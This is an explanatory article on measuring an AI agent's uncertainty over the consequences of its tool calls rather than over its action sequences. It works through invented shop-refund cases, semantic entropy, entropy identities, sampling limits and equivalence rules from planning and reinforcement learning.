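# Measuring an AI agent's uncertainty over consequences rather than action sequences

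## What is the difference between uncertainty about actions and uncertainty about consequences?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same agent can act differently each time it is given the same task. These differences don't always change the outcome, and outcomes can also vary when the agent takes the same actions. Even so, researchers in uncertainty quantification, the field concerned with estimating how far to trust a model's output, often treat variation in an agent's actions as a sign that something may go wrong.

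The difference matters most when a tool changes something outside the conversation. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) note that a wrong call can have irreversible effects, such as transferring money or deleting data. They propose that a system hold back or defer to a human when its uncertainty is high. This safeguard works only if the system measures its uncertainty about the transfer or deletion.

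### A refund, run ten times

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer its customers, and a customer writes, "Please refund my order." The agent can make tool calls, which are requests to outside software with particular arguments, such as a refund for order 1041. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* separates tools that retrieve data from tools that take actions, such as updating a customer record. The shop's agent has both kinds, so it can look up customers, orders and policies, and it can issue refunds.

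The state of the environment is the condition of everything the tools can read or change, which in this shop is the database of orders and payments. The action sequence is the ordered list of tool calls and messages the agent produces in one run. The trajectory is the full record of the run, including what the tools and the customer returned. The outcome is what the run changes in the world, counting only what the chosen description records. If the description covers only which order the shop refunded and for how much, two runs that issue the same refund have the same outcome, even if the agent made two lookups in one and five in the other.

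*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test that follows this pattern. An agent talks to a simulated customer and works on a database that it can reach only through tools. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle. The conversation can take any course and the agent can look up anything, but the run passes only if the sole change to the database is the return of that item from the right order, with the refund going to the right credit card. The agent's replies must also contain two amounts the customer asked for. Eight of the fifteen tools in the retail version cannot write to the database.

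In three invented cases, an agent handles the refund request ten times, each time starting from a fresh copy of the same database. The cases show how the amount of variation in the agent's actions can differ from the amount of variation in the outcomes.

- **Case A.** The customer has one order. The agent follows five different call sequences, each of them twice. In some runs it finds the customer by email and in others by postcode; sometimes it checks the refund policy or the payment method first. All ten runs end in the same database, with order 1041 refunded in full.
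- **Case B.** The customer has two recent orders, a kettle (1041) and a coat (1042), and the message does not say which one to refund. Every run uses the same tools in the same order: find customer, list orders, issue refund. Six runs refund the kettle and four refund the coat.
- **Case C.** The customer has one order, and the agent makes exactly the same calls with the same arguments in all ten runs. The payment system accepts the refund seven times and declines it three times.

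To compare the cases one needs a measure of spread, and the usual choice is entropy. Entropy is zero when every run falls into the same group. It grows as the runs divide among more groups, and as they divide more evenly. The unit is the bit: an even split between two groups gives one bit, and an even split among four gives two. Action entropy is the spread of the action sequences an agent might produce on a task. Outcome entropy is the spread of the outcome classes in which its runs might end, where an outcome class is a set of runs treated as having the same outcome. (Semantic entropy, an older relative, groups written answers by meaning in much the same way.)

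| | Spread of tool names | Spread of full calls | Spread of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: five routes, one refund | 2.3 bits | 2.3 bits | 0 bits |
| Case B: one routine, two possible orders | 0 bits | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Case C: one call, two replies | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.88 bits |

Counting action sequences raises a false alarm in Case A, where the actions look the most uncertain of the three cases but the result is certain. Counting tool names misses Case B because the only difference is an order number. Comparing the full text of the calls catches Case B but still raises the false alarm in Case A. It can also add new false alarms because, as Ye and colleagues note, two calls can differ in spacing or argument order and still mean the same thing. Even comparing the full text misses Case C, because the agent did nothing differently.

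### The same patterns in real agents

Case A has a close counterpart in *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which ran an agent ten times in a simulated household on the task of putting a saltshaker on a cabinet. All ten runs succeeded. Five began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop, but all ten reached a second countertop and took identical actions from there. An exact comparison of whole sequences would have counted the early differences as disagreement about the task.

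That example was chosen as an illustration, but *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) gives some idea of how common the pattern is. Mehta gave four models 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents, and ran each question ten times per model. The models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct action sequences per question. Depending on the model, between 8% and 38% of the questions produced four or more sequences and still had a correct majority answer. An alarm triggered by the number of sequences would have been a false alarm for all of these questions.

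But the same experiment also shows why researchers use action variation. Models were 82–87% accurate on questions where they took at most two distinct action sequences, and 41–65% accurate where they took four or more. Part of this gap reflects question difficulty, since hard questions produce both more variation and more errors. Action variation therefore helps predict failure, though much of it is harmless.

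The closest real evidence for Case B comes from simulated shopping. Ma and colleagues tested several measures by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One measure, from Bouchard and Chauhan's *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), compared only which kinds of action appeared in each run. It scored exactly 0.500 on the shopping tasks for all three models. Ma and colleagues suggest this may be because nearly every run, including those that buy the wrong thing, follows the same routine of searching, clicking on a product, selecting options and buying. Bouchard and Chauhan acknowledge that comparing action types ignores the actions' arguments and may penalise valid alternatives. They also tried having a separate model judge whether two runs reached the same outcome.

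Adding the arguments helps only slightly. When Ma and colleagues included them in their measure, which compares actions taken from matching situations, its average AUROC rose from 0.794 to 0.811. The gain was clearest in the household tasks, where "go to" means little without a destination. In a third environment, which has around 200 distinct and descriptively named tools, the tool names alone did slightly better.

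Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, reports that argument differences are mostly harmless. He ran six models ten times each on 19 office-type tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of tool order averaged 0.87 and the agreement of arguments averaged 0.69, but only tool order predicted correctness. Many of the argument differences were like "Alice" versus "alice" in a search that ignores capitals. The scoring partly favours this result, because a run counted as correct only if it had called all the required tools, so a missing tool lowered both tool-order similarity and correctness. But the finding is plausible and fits with Case B. Most argument differences change nothing, though a few change which order the shop refunds, so a measure that weights them all equally will mostly register the harmless ones.

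Ambiguous requests are a common source of harmful differences in outcome between runs. While writing their tasks, Yao and colleagues noticed that if an instruction left out the preferred payment method, the simulated customer could answer differently from one trial to the next, which would change the final database. They rewrote the instructions until only one outcome was possible, which makes grading reliable but removes much of the ambiguity that real customers bring. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) measured how ambiguity affects reliability. In one test, an agent solved about 78% of desktop tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% every time. In a separate experiment, they rewrote the instructions to make the success criteria explicit, and the share of tasks that a GPT-5 agent solved in all of three runs rose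 from 45% to 58%.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) checked 15 models for rule violations in simulated airline customer service and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common. It also found that agents were more consistent from run to run in the types of action they took than in the order they took them. Comparing the order of actions would therefore pick up a good deal of variation that doesn't show whether the refund was right.

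Case C is realistic, but most tests leave it out. Stripe's *_refund.py*, a file in the payment company's software library, has a field for the reason a refund failed when the payment network declined it. The database in τ-bench responds to a given call in a fixed way, and Yagubyan made all his tools deterministic to isolate the variation that comes from the model. This is sensible for studying models, but good results on these tests don't show how an agent would handle a payment system that sometimes declines refunds.

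Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues come closer to Case C. They removed the randomness from text generation, so an agent shown identical screens should have produced identical actions. One such agent, OpenCUA, succeeded in 26% of single runs but solved only 18% of tasks in all three runs. The remaining variation probably came from the environment. This is not a pure instance of Case C, because a small change on the screen can also change the agent's actions.

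### Uncertainty over a whole trajectory

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general description of the problem so far. Earlier work on language models mostly studied uncertainty about a single answer to a question. This paper defines an agent's uncertainty as joint uncertainty over its entire trajectory, which includes actions, observations (whatever the user and the tools return) and environment states. The environment state combines the conversation record, which the agent can see, with the database, which it can see only in part and only through its tools.

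If we measure uncertainty by entropy, the total is a sum that starts with the uncertainty in the task and the customer's first message. Each turn then adds the uncertainty about what the agent will do, given everything so far, and about what response it will get. On this account, a good estimate should be lower on average for runs that succeed than for runs that fail.

This formulation covers all three refund cases. In Cases A and B, the uncertainty is in the agent's actions, though in Case B it starts with a message that didn't specify which order. In Case C, all the uncertainty comes from the payment system's reply. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a model cannot use introspection to estimate the uncertainty added by noisy tools and changing environments. This uncertainty is difficult to measure in practice. When Oh and colleagues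 used the agent's own model to estimate the probability of a simulated customer's messages, its estimates differed markedly from those of the model that had produced the messages.

The paper's trial of existing methods measured only uncertainty about actions. Across two models and two customer-service domains, the AUROC for predicting success or failure ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, and many of the scores were close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The low scores may be due as much to crude estimates of uncertainty as to leaving out observations.

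The formulation assumes that a given action changes the database by a fixed rule. The paper notes in a footnote that the change can be random in general, and adds in its limitations section that the formulation may not suit environments that evolve randomly. A system where payments sometimes fail is a small example.

The other limit is that a trajectory contains much more than its outcome. The ten runs of Case A have high trajectory uncertainty and no outcome uncertainty. If a run's record determines what the run changed, outcome uncertainty can never exceed trajectory uncertainty, but it can be far lower. Oh and colleagues list a version of this among their open problems: high uncertainty at a step may mean that the agent does not know the right action, or only that several actions are valid, and the measure cannot distinguish the two. Outcome entropy resolves this ambiguity for Case A by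 ignoring all differences between runs that do not affect the result.

### What this means for asking a human

Escalation means handing a decision to a human before the agent proceeds. Developers can already build this in with a setting described in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, which pauses a run until a person approves or rejects a tool call, such as one that cancels a customer's order. Developers must still choose when to pause. A gate is a rule that allows, blocks or escalates an action, and an uncertainty estimate is one input it can use.

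A gate might escalate whenever ten trial runs produce more than one sequence of tool names. In Case A, it would escalate to a staff member who has nothing to decide, because every run ends in the same correct refund. In Case B, it would let the refund through despite a 40% chance that the refund is for the coat and a 60% chance that it is for the kettle. Asking the customer one question would have established which item to refund.

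Needless interruptions can also make reviewers less careful. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to human review produces rubber-stamp approvals. A gate that requests review for harmless variation in an agent's actions encourages the same habit, and reviewers may then approve a refund that needed attention.

In Case C, the agent knows that three refunds in ten fail, so it should wait for confirmation before it tells the customer that the money is on its way. Having a human approve the call beforehand does not make the payment system any more likely to accept it. The agent should also not treat a low spread as permission to act, since ten runs can agree on the wrong order. Ma and colleagues say that high consistency on their own measure should not be enough to authorise consequential actions.

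A gate based on outcomes first needs a rule for which outcomes count as the same. A refund to the original card and a refund in store credit may be equivalent for the shop's accountant but not for the customer. The gate also needs a way to estimate the spread of outcomes, since no shop can issue ten real refunds to see how they turn out. Even then, an estimate of 0.97 bits isn't enough to decide whether the agent should go ahead, ask the customer or call a member of staff. That depends on how bad each mistake would be and on what the person asked could do to help.

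## How is uncertainty over outcomes calculated?

The standard way to estimate a spread of outcomes is adapted from semantic entropy, which groups written answers by meaning. The version for agents groups runs by outcome instead, although some steps are harder for an agent than for a single answer.

### Semantic entropy

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of text, but users care about what the text means. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that might write either "France's capital is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital", where only the wording is uncertain.

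The researchers sample several answers to the same question, group them by meaning, and compute entropy over the groups instead of over the individual answers. They use a smaller language model to check whether two answers imply each other, given the question, and put them in the same group if they do.

The entropy of a set of groups is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of one group and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose, as in an example from Kuhn and colleagues, that a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives 1.36 bits. Putting the Paris answers together leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. (The paper uses natural logarithms, so its figures for the same example are 0.94 and 0.33.)

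Entropy over the meanings of sampled answers predicts errors better than entropy over their wordings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested the meaning-based measure, called semantic entropy, on 30 combinations of model and question set, with ten sampled answers per question. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats in every sample.

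The main version of the method uses the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a discrete version, which counts answers instead. If seven answers out of ten fall into one group, that group's probability is 0.7. The discrete version did about as well, and it suits agents better because the probability of a whole run depends on the customer and the tools as well as on the model. Oh and colleagues also point out that many of the strongest models don't consistently provide word probabilities.

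Errors in grouping answers change the uncertainty score. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model answered a question about the launch of a television service with "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these into separate groups and reported uncertainty, although for most purposes the answers agree. *Position* (2026) argues that semantic entropy is a clustering method, so its score can be no better than its clusters, and splitting one belief into several groups inflates the uncertainty. Merging answers that differ in an important way would make the score too low.

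### From answers to runs

For an agent, the discrete procedure becomes:

1. Fix the request and the starting state of the environment, such as the shop's database.
2. Run the agent n times, each time from a fresh copy of that state.
3. Assign the result of each run to an outcome class.
4. Divide the number of runs in each class by n, and put these shares into the entropy formula.

In Case B, for example, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and the formula gives 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32, or 0.97 bits.

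The measured uncertainty depends on the agent's settings, including the model's temperature, which controls how random its text is. Kuhn and colleagues found that an intermediate temperature gave the best AUROC. Low temperatures produced too little variety to reveal the model's uncertainty, and high ones made its answers less accurate. A company that tests its agent at one temperature and deploys it at another may measure a different spread of outcomes from the one the deployed agent produces.

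Step 3 differs most from the original method. Ye and colleagues tried semantic entropy on single tool calls and found that a model trained to compare sentences grouped the calls badly. They then grouped calls with identical text, and later improved on this by comparing each call's parsed structure, which ignores differences in spacing. Comparing calls is not enough because, as Lin and colleagues observe, two different database queries can return the same result, while identical calls can give different results after the environment changes. The rule for which outcomes count as the same therefore has to fit the task.

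### How action entropy and outcome entropy are related

Lin and colleagues also note that variation across sampled runs comes from both the model's uncertainty and randomness in the environment. Standard results about entropy help separate the two.

Let A be the action sequence and O the outcome class. H(A) is the action entropy and H(O) is the outcome entropy. H(O|A) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains, on average, for someone who knows the action sequence. H(A|O) is the uncertainty about the action sequence that remains for someone who knows the outcome. These four quantities always satisfy

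H(A) + H(O|A) = H(O) + H(A|O)

Each side is the joint entropy of the action sequence and the outcome. Xie explains in *Lecture 3* that the total is the same whichever of the two we learn first.

H(A|O) measures harmless differences between action sequences that end in the same outcome class. H(O|A) measures differences in outcome that the actions don't explain, such as those caused by a payment system that sometimes declines a refund.

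If each action sequence fixes its outcome, then H(O|A) is zero and the identity becomes

H(A) = H(O) + H(A|O)

Entropy is never negative, so outcome entropy cannot exceed action entropy. More generally, applying a fixed function to a random quantity cannot increase its entropy, which *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) lists among the basic properties of entropy. In a test environment with no randomness of its own, an agent that always acts the same way always gets the same outcome, and an agent with 2 bits of action entropy can have anywhere from 0 to 2 bits of outcome entropy.

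This limit disappears when the environment is random. Rearranging the first identity gives

H(O) − H(A) = H(O|A) − H(A|O)

so outcome entropy is the larger of the two whenever the environment adds more variation than the agent's harmless choices account for. Case C is the extreme example.

Most real tasks will have some variation that is harmless and some that matters. Suppose the agent runs the request from Case B ten times, each time finding the customer by email or by postcode and then refunding one of the two orders. It refunds the kettle in seven runs, after finding the customer by email in four and by postcode in three. It refunds the coat in the other three runs, after finding the customer by email in two and by postcode in one.

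The action sequences have shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an action entropy of 1.85 bits. Seven runs refund the kettle and three refund the coat, so the outcome entropy is 0.88 bits. The harmless remainder can also be calculated directly from the entropy within each outcome. The kettle runs split four to three between two action sequences, which gives 0.99 bits, and the coat runs split two to one, which gives 0.92 bits. Weighting these by 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.97 bits, which is the difference between the action and outcome entropies. Slightly more than half of the action entropy comes from how the agent looked up the customer.

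| | Action entropy, H(A) | Outcome entropy, H(O) | Harmless variation in actions | Variation in outcomes that actions don't explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: five routes, one refund | 2.32 | 0 | 2.32 | 0 |
| Case B: one routine, two possible orders | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Case C: one call, two replies | 0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Mixed example: two routes, two possible orders | 1.85 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0 |

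*Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) gives an example of harmless variation in a robot's actions. The robot has to put two moka pots on a stove and can start with either one, so the entropy of its sampled actions is much higher than on comparable tasks, even when each plan is precise. Uncertainty measured around the robot's chosen plan rises only modestly. When the robot used this measure to decide when to replan, it made 14.7% fewer decisions. Although the measure doesn't count outcomes, it removes the same kind of variation as one that does.

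Action entropy and outcome entropy do not show whether the agent's choice affects the outcome. For example, an agent might pick at random between two equally good lookups in a shop whose payment system declines half of all refunds. Both entropies are then 1 bit, as they are when the agent picks at random between the kettle and the coat, but the choice of lookup has no effect on the outcome. The two cases differ in H(O|A), which is 1 bit with the faulty payment system and 0 bits with the choice between the kettle and the coat.

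The identities also don't show where randomness came from. Suppose the agent in Case C apologises after a declined refund and sends a confirmation after a successful one. These messages are part of the action sequence, so action entropy is now 0.88 bits and H(O|A) is zero, even though the payment system is still the only source of chance. The turn-by-turn sum that Oh and colleagues propose avoids this problem because it counts the uncertainty when the payment system replies and adds nothing for an apology that always follows a decline.

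### Why ten runs may not be enough

The calculations so far treat the shares in ten runs as if they were the true probabilities. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, note that methods of this kind typically use only about ten samples, partly because generating more takes a lot of computation. Ten runs are too few to find rare outcomes reliably.

If an outcome has probability p, the chance that it never appears in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if the agent refunds the wrong order one time in twenty, the chance that the error never appears in ten trial runs is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

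Ten identical outcomes are weak evidence that the outcome is certain. If the other outcomes had a combined probability of 26%, ten identical runs would occur about 5% of the time, so 26% is the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that another run would end differently. The measured entropy is zero, but a true entropy of about 0.8 bits would be within that bound. It takes 59 identical runs to bring the bound below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. Oh and colleagues already consider repeated sampling to take too much compute for long tasks.

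Counting also underestimates entropy on average, because it leaves out any classes that didn't appear in the sample. When one outcome has a 95% chance and another 5%, the true entropy is 0.29 bits, but the average estimate from ten runs is 0.21. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found the same bias in language models' answers. The researchers didn't know the true entropy, so they compared estimates from small samples with one that used a hundred samples and the model's probabilities.

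One way to correct for missing classes uses the share of runs whose class appears exactly once. This share estimates the chance that the next run will end in an unseen class. If six runs refund the kettle, three refund the coat and one refunds both, the estimate is one in ten, and an adjusted formula raises the entropy accordingly. McCabe and colleagues combined this idea with a measure of how similar the answers are. Their estimate had a lower error than plain counting for all five models on all four question sets.

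The simple correction changes nothing when all ten outcomes are identical, because no class appears exactly once and the estimated chance of a new outcome is therefore zero. This is also the case in which a shop is most likely to let its agent proceed. McCabe and Huang add that no entropy estimator is unbiased in general, and that low-bias estimators can vary widely from sample to sample.

Small samples distort action entropy more than outcome entropy, since there are usually many more possible action sequences than outcomes. Entropy estimated from ten runs can't exceed 3.32 bits. An agent that never repeats a sequence in ten runs gets this score whether it has twenty possible sequences or twenty thousand, so the measured gap between action entropy and outcome entropy is probably too small.

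If every sequence appears only once, each has just one recorded outcome, so the estimate of H(O|A) is always zero, even if payments fail at random. To measure the environment's randomness, a tester has to repeat the same calls from the same starting state.

### Adding a tool's own uncertainty

Someone who already knows how reliable a tool is can include the tool's uncertainty directly in the calculation instead of estimating it from repeated runs. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025) show how to do this in *Tools in the Loop* for a system in which a language model reads a question, calls a tool, reads the tool's output and answers.

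The full formula for the entropy of the answer's meaning has five terms. Three add the uncertainty about the call, the output given the call, and the answer given the output. The other two subtract the uncertainty that remains about the call and the output once the answer is known. As with H(A|O), this removes variation that didn't affect the result.

The subtracted terms are hard to estimate, so Lymperopoulos and Sarathy also propose a much simpler sum:

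uncertainty = H(answer's meaning, given the tool's output) + H(tool's output, given the call)

This approximation assumes that the answer depends closely on the tool's output and that the question contains everything needed to make the call.

They tested it on questions that required classifying a flower from its measurements. The tool was a simulated classifier that guessed at random for half the flowers and was usually right about the others. For three small language models, the simple sum predicted which answers were correct with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85. Used alone, the tool's entropy scored between 0.69 and 0.81, and the entropy of the final answer's meaning scored between 0.62 and 0.67. The full formula did worse than the simple sum for all three models, probably because of errors in estimating the subtracted terms. On similar questions about diabetes, adding the answer's entropy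 to the tool's raised the AUROC by 0.15 for one model and hardly at all for the other two.

The results show that a measure limited to the model's text can miss most of the useful information. But the experiment used a deliberately unreliable tool and gave the method the tool's exact probabilities, so the tool's entropy was almost certain to help. A shop would instead have to estimate its payment system's failure rate from past refunds.

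In the refund cases, the simple sum is correct for Case C but wrong for Case B. In Case C it gives 0.88 bits, all from the payment system. In Case B it gives zero, because each call reliably refunds the order specified in it and the agent then reports the refund correctly. The sum leaves out the uncertainty over which call the agent makes. Its assumption fails in Case B because the customer's message doesn't contain everything needed to make the call.

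Restoring the missing term requires computing the entropy of the tool calls themselves. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy didn't group calls by meaning because their tools were simple to call. When the same call can be worded in many ways, such as a question to another language model, they advise grouping equivalent calls and computing entropy over the groups. They also expect the simple sum to become less accurate over several rounds of tool use, as errors accumulate.

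### How to judge an uncertainty score

The AUROC is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success has the lower uncertainty, with ties counting as half. Suppose three successful runs come from tasks with outcome entropies of 0, 0.47 and 0.88 bits, and two failed runs come from tasks with entropies of 0.72 and 0.97 bits. The success has the lower entropy in five of the six pairs, the exception being the success at 0.88 and the failure at 0.72, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

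AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a score that is always 30% too low has the same AUROC as the correct one. An entropy estimate from ten runs can therefore be biased and still predict failure well. However, ties are common, because ten runs of a task with two possible outcomes can produce only six different entropy values.

An AUROC measured on one kind of task may not hold for a mixture of tasks. Ye and colleagues tested a score that averages the model's uncertainty over the words of a tool call. Its AUROC was 0.76 on requests that needed one call and 0.72 on requests that needed several, but 0.71 on the two sets combined. The combined figure is more relevant to a gate that uses one threshold for all requests.

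A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if it gives many runs a 90% chance of success, about 90% of them should succeed. A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Predictions are grouped into bins by stated probability, and the error is the average gap between the mean prediction and the actual success rate in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. With two bins of 100 runs each, one at 90% where 80 succeed and one at 60% where 60 succeed, the gaps are 10 and 0 percentage points, so the error is 5 points.

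A score can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. Lin and colleagues point out that a system that always outputs the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish good runs from bad ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. Halving every probability in a perfect ranking would leave the AUROC at 1 but ruin the calibration. A gate that weighs the harm of a wrong refund against the burden of asking needs calibrated probabilities, while one that sends the riskiest tenth of its cases to a human needs only a good ranking.

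Calibration applies to probabilities, so it doesn't apply directly to entropy, but the counts used to calculate entropy also give probabilities. If seven runs in ten refund the kettle, the estimated chance that the next run will do the same is 70%. This equals the estimated chance of success only if refunding the kettle is correct.

Calibrated probabilities for separate steps don't always combine into a calibrated probability for the whole run. Lin and colleagues show this with an agent that must complete two steps, each with a 50% chance of success. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 25% chance that the run succeeds. But if both steps succeed or fail together, perhaps because both depend on finding the right customer record, the true chance is 50%. If the conditions that make one step succeed make the other fail, it is zero. Counting the outcomes of complete runs avoids this error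 because it includes any dependence between the steps.

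## When do two action sequences count as having the same consequences?

Calculating outcome entropy requires a rule for deciding which runs ended the same way. Lin and colleagues argue that the models used to compare written answers don't provide such a rule for actions, because the text of an action doesn't determine what it achieves. Whether two steps in a web browser are equivalent, for example, depends on the agent's goal. An agent can open a kettle's product page through the search box or through the kitchen menu. These routes are equivalent if the goal is to buy the kettle, but not if it is to test the search box. Entropy over actions therefore needs an equivalence relation defined for the task.

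An equivalence relation sorts runs into groups that don't overlap. Every run must match itself, and if run 1 matches run 2, then run 2 must match run 1. If run 1 matches run 2 and run 2 matches run 3, then run 1 must also match run 3. This last condition is easy to break. If a shop treats refunds within 50p of each other as the same, £20.00 matches £20.40 and £20.40 matches £20.80, but £20.00 doesn't match £20.80, so it is unclear how many groups the three refunds form. Rounding to the nearest pound gives clear groups, but it separates £20.49 from £20.51.

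The strictest rule treats two runs as the same only if they contain the same calls with the same arguments in the same order, so all the harmless variation in Case A still counts as a difference. Researchers in planning and reinforcement learning have developed looser rules, mostly to avoid solving the same problem twice.

### The same calls in a different order

In AI planning, a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and effects. Two actions interfere if one prevents the other from running or if their effects conflict. Swapping two neighbouring actions doesn't change the outcome if they don't interfere and neither establishes a precondition of the other.

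The shop's agent can check the refund policy and the payment method in either order. It can't issue the refund before finding the customer's orders, because the refund call needs an order number. The calls "set the status to refunded" and "set the status to closed" run in either order, but swapping them changes the final status, because the later call determines it.

*Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans* (Bäckström, 2011) uses a toy-car factory as an example. To fit wheels to a chassis, the factory must move the wheels to a workstation, pressurise an air container, inflate the tyres, move the chassis to the workstation and mount the wheels. Inflating the tyres has to come after the first two steps and mounting has to come last, but the chassis can arrive at any point before mounting, so there are eight valid orders. An agent that chose each with equal probability would have 3 bits of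 action entropy and no outcome entropy. In Bäckström's definition, a plan that leaves some steps unordered is valid only if every order it allows reaches the goal.

Testing only whether neighbouring steps can be swapped can miss equivalent sequences. The finished car also needs a top, which the factory mounts at a different workstation. The factory can mount the top or the wheels first and get the same car. But no series of valid swaps between neighbouring steps turns one order into the other, because the chassis would be at the wrong workstation partway through the swaps.

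A simpler rule is to ignore order. Top-quality planning is the task of finding every plan up to a given cost. In its unordered version, two valid plans are equivalent if they contain the same actions the same number of times. *Some Orders Are Important* (Katz, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a compromise in which the user lists the actions whose order matters. Two plans are then equivalent if they contain the same actions and the listed ones appear in the same order.

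In their example, action *a* moves a setting from 0 to 1, action *b* moves it from 1 to 2, and action *c* changes a separate setting. The valid plans are *abc*, *acb* and *cab*. The unordered rule puts all three in one class. If the user lists *b* and *c*, *acb* and *cab* stay in the same class because *c* comes before *b* in both, but *abc* forms its own class. In the most extreme of their test problems, grouping plans reduced about 4 million lowest-cost plans to eight.

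They preserve some orders partly because a planner's model may leave out a precondition or an effect. A model of an agent's tools can have the same gaps. In Case C, where the payment system declines three refunds in ten, the agent could issue the refund and then email a confirmation, or send the email first. Both orders end in the same state if the refund goes through, but if it is declined, sending the email first misinforms the customer. A model in which refunds always succeed would treat the two orders as equivalent.

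Runs can also differ because one contains extra steps. *Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning* (2024) describes a planner that can leave out a plan if it keeps another that uses a subset of its actions. This rule could discard a run that checks the refund policy and keep one that goes straight to the refund. The rule works in only one direction, so it isn't an equivalence relation. It is also unsafe for agents unless the extra steps are known to be harmless, because an extra step could be a policy check or an email to a stranger.

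### The same final state

Another approach is to compare only the states that the actions lead to. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) shows why this matters for agents that learn by trial and error. Many training methods reward these agents for high action entropy to keep them exploring, but this doesn't work well when several actions do the same thing.

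In their example, an agent has three actions, two of which lead to the same state and one to a different state. Choosing each action with equal probability gives 1.58 bits of action entropy. But the agent reaches the first state two thirds of the time, so the entropy of the next state is only 0.92 bits. Reaching each state half the time would give 1 bit.

In environments without randomness, an action's redundancy score is the total probability the agent gives to other actions with the same result. If the agent chooses evenly among three actions and only two have the same result, those two each score one third and the other scores zero.

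Baram and colleagues tested the effect in a simulated building with four rooms. The goal was on the far left, and they gave the agents many copies of the action "right". As the number of copies grew, an agent trained with the usual entropy reward stayed near its starting point and didn't reach the goal. An agent trained to account for redundancy did reach it.

When the environment is random, they split the entropy of the next state into two parts. One is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The other measures how much the results of each action differ from the agent's average results. Applied to whole runs, this becomes

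H(O) = H(O|A) + I(A;O)

where I(A;O), the mutual information, is the number of bits that the action sequence reveals about the outcome. In the earlier pair of examples where both entropies were 1 bit, it is 0 bits for the choice of lookup and 1 bit for the choice between the kettle and the coat.

The most direct way to find equivalent actions is to try them all from the same state. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, did this for eight video games from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. Every game offers the same 15 actions, some of which have identical effects. Keshari sampled 400 states per game through random play and copied each one. From each copied state, Keshari tried every action, followed by four steps of doing nothing. Two actions counted as equivalent if they produced the same images and rewards, and if the game ended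 at the same point for both or for neither. Repeating an action from the same state always gave the same result, so any difference came from the choice of action.

Keshari then added the probabilities that trained agents gave to equivalent actions and recalculated the entropy. One version merged only actions that were equivalent in every sampled state of the game. The other merged any actions that were equivalent in the state the agent was in. The table shows the results converted to bits.

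| Game | Distinct classes among 15 actions | Entropy before merging | Merged across the game | Merged state by state | Fall, state by state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 11 | 2.59 | 1.76 | 1.62 | 37% |
| Fruitbot | 4 | 3.00 | 1.14 | 1.01 | 66% |
| Bigfish | 9 | 2.85 | 2.03 | 1.91 | 33% |
| Coinrun | 9 | 3.26 | 2.20 | 1.34 | 59% |
| Miner | 5 | 3.01 | 1.60 | 1.03 | 66% |
| Dodgeball | 10 | 3.50 | 2.59 | 2.39 | 32% |
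| Bossfight | 10 | 3.36 | 2.47 | 1.97 | 41% |
| Heist | 9 | 3.71 | 2.57 | 2.44 | 34% |

Keshari's headline figure, that 32–66% of the entropy lies among actions with identical effects, comes from merging actions separately in each state. The number of distinct classes is instead counted over each whole game, and merging actions into those classes reduces entropy by only 26–62%. The gap is largest in Coinrun, where the reduction is 33% across the game and 59% state by state. Merging by state removes more entropy because actions that differ somewhere in a game often have the same effect in a particular state. Similarly, "refund the latest order" and "refund order 1041" are equivalent for a customer whose only order is 1041, but may not be for a customer with two orders.

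Merging also changed which agents looked undecided. With cut-offs that Keshari chose, the original entropy flagged six of the eight games, but only two remained flagged after merging state by state. Miner was no longer flagged, and the agents trained on it scored about five times as much as random play on new levels.

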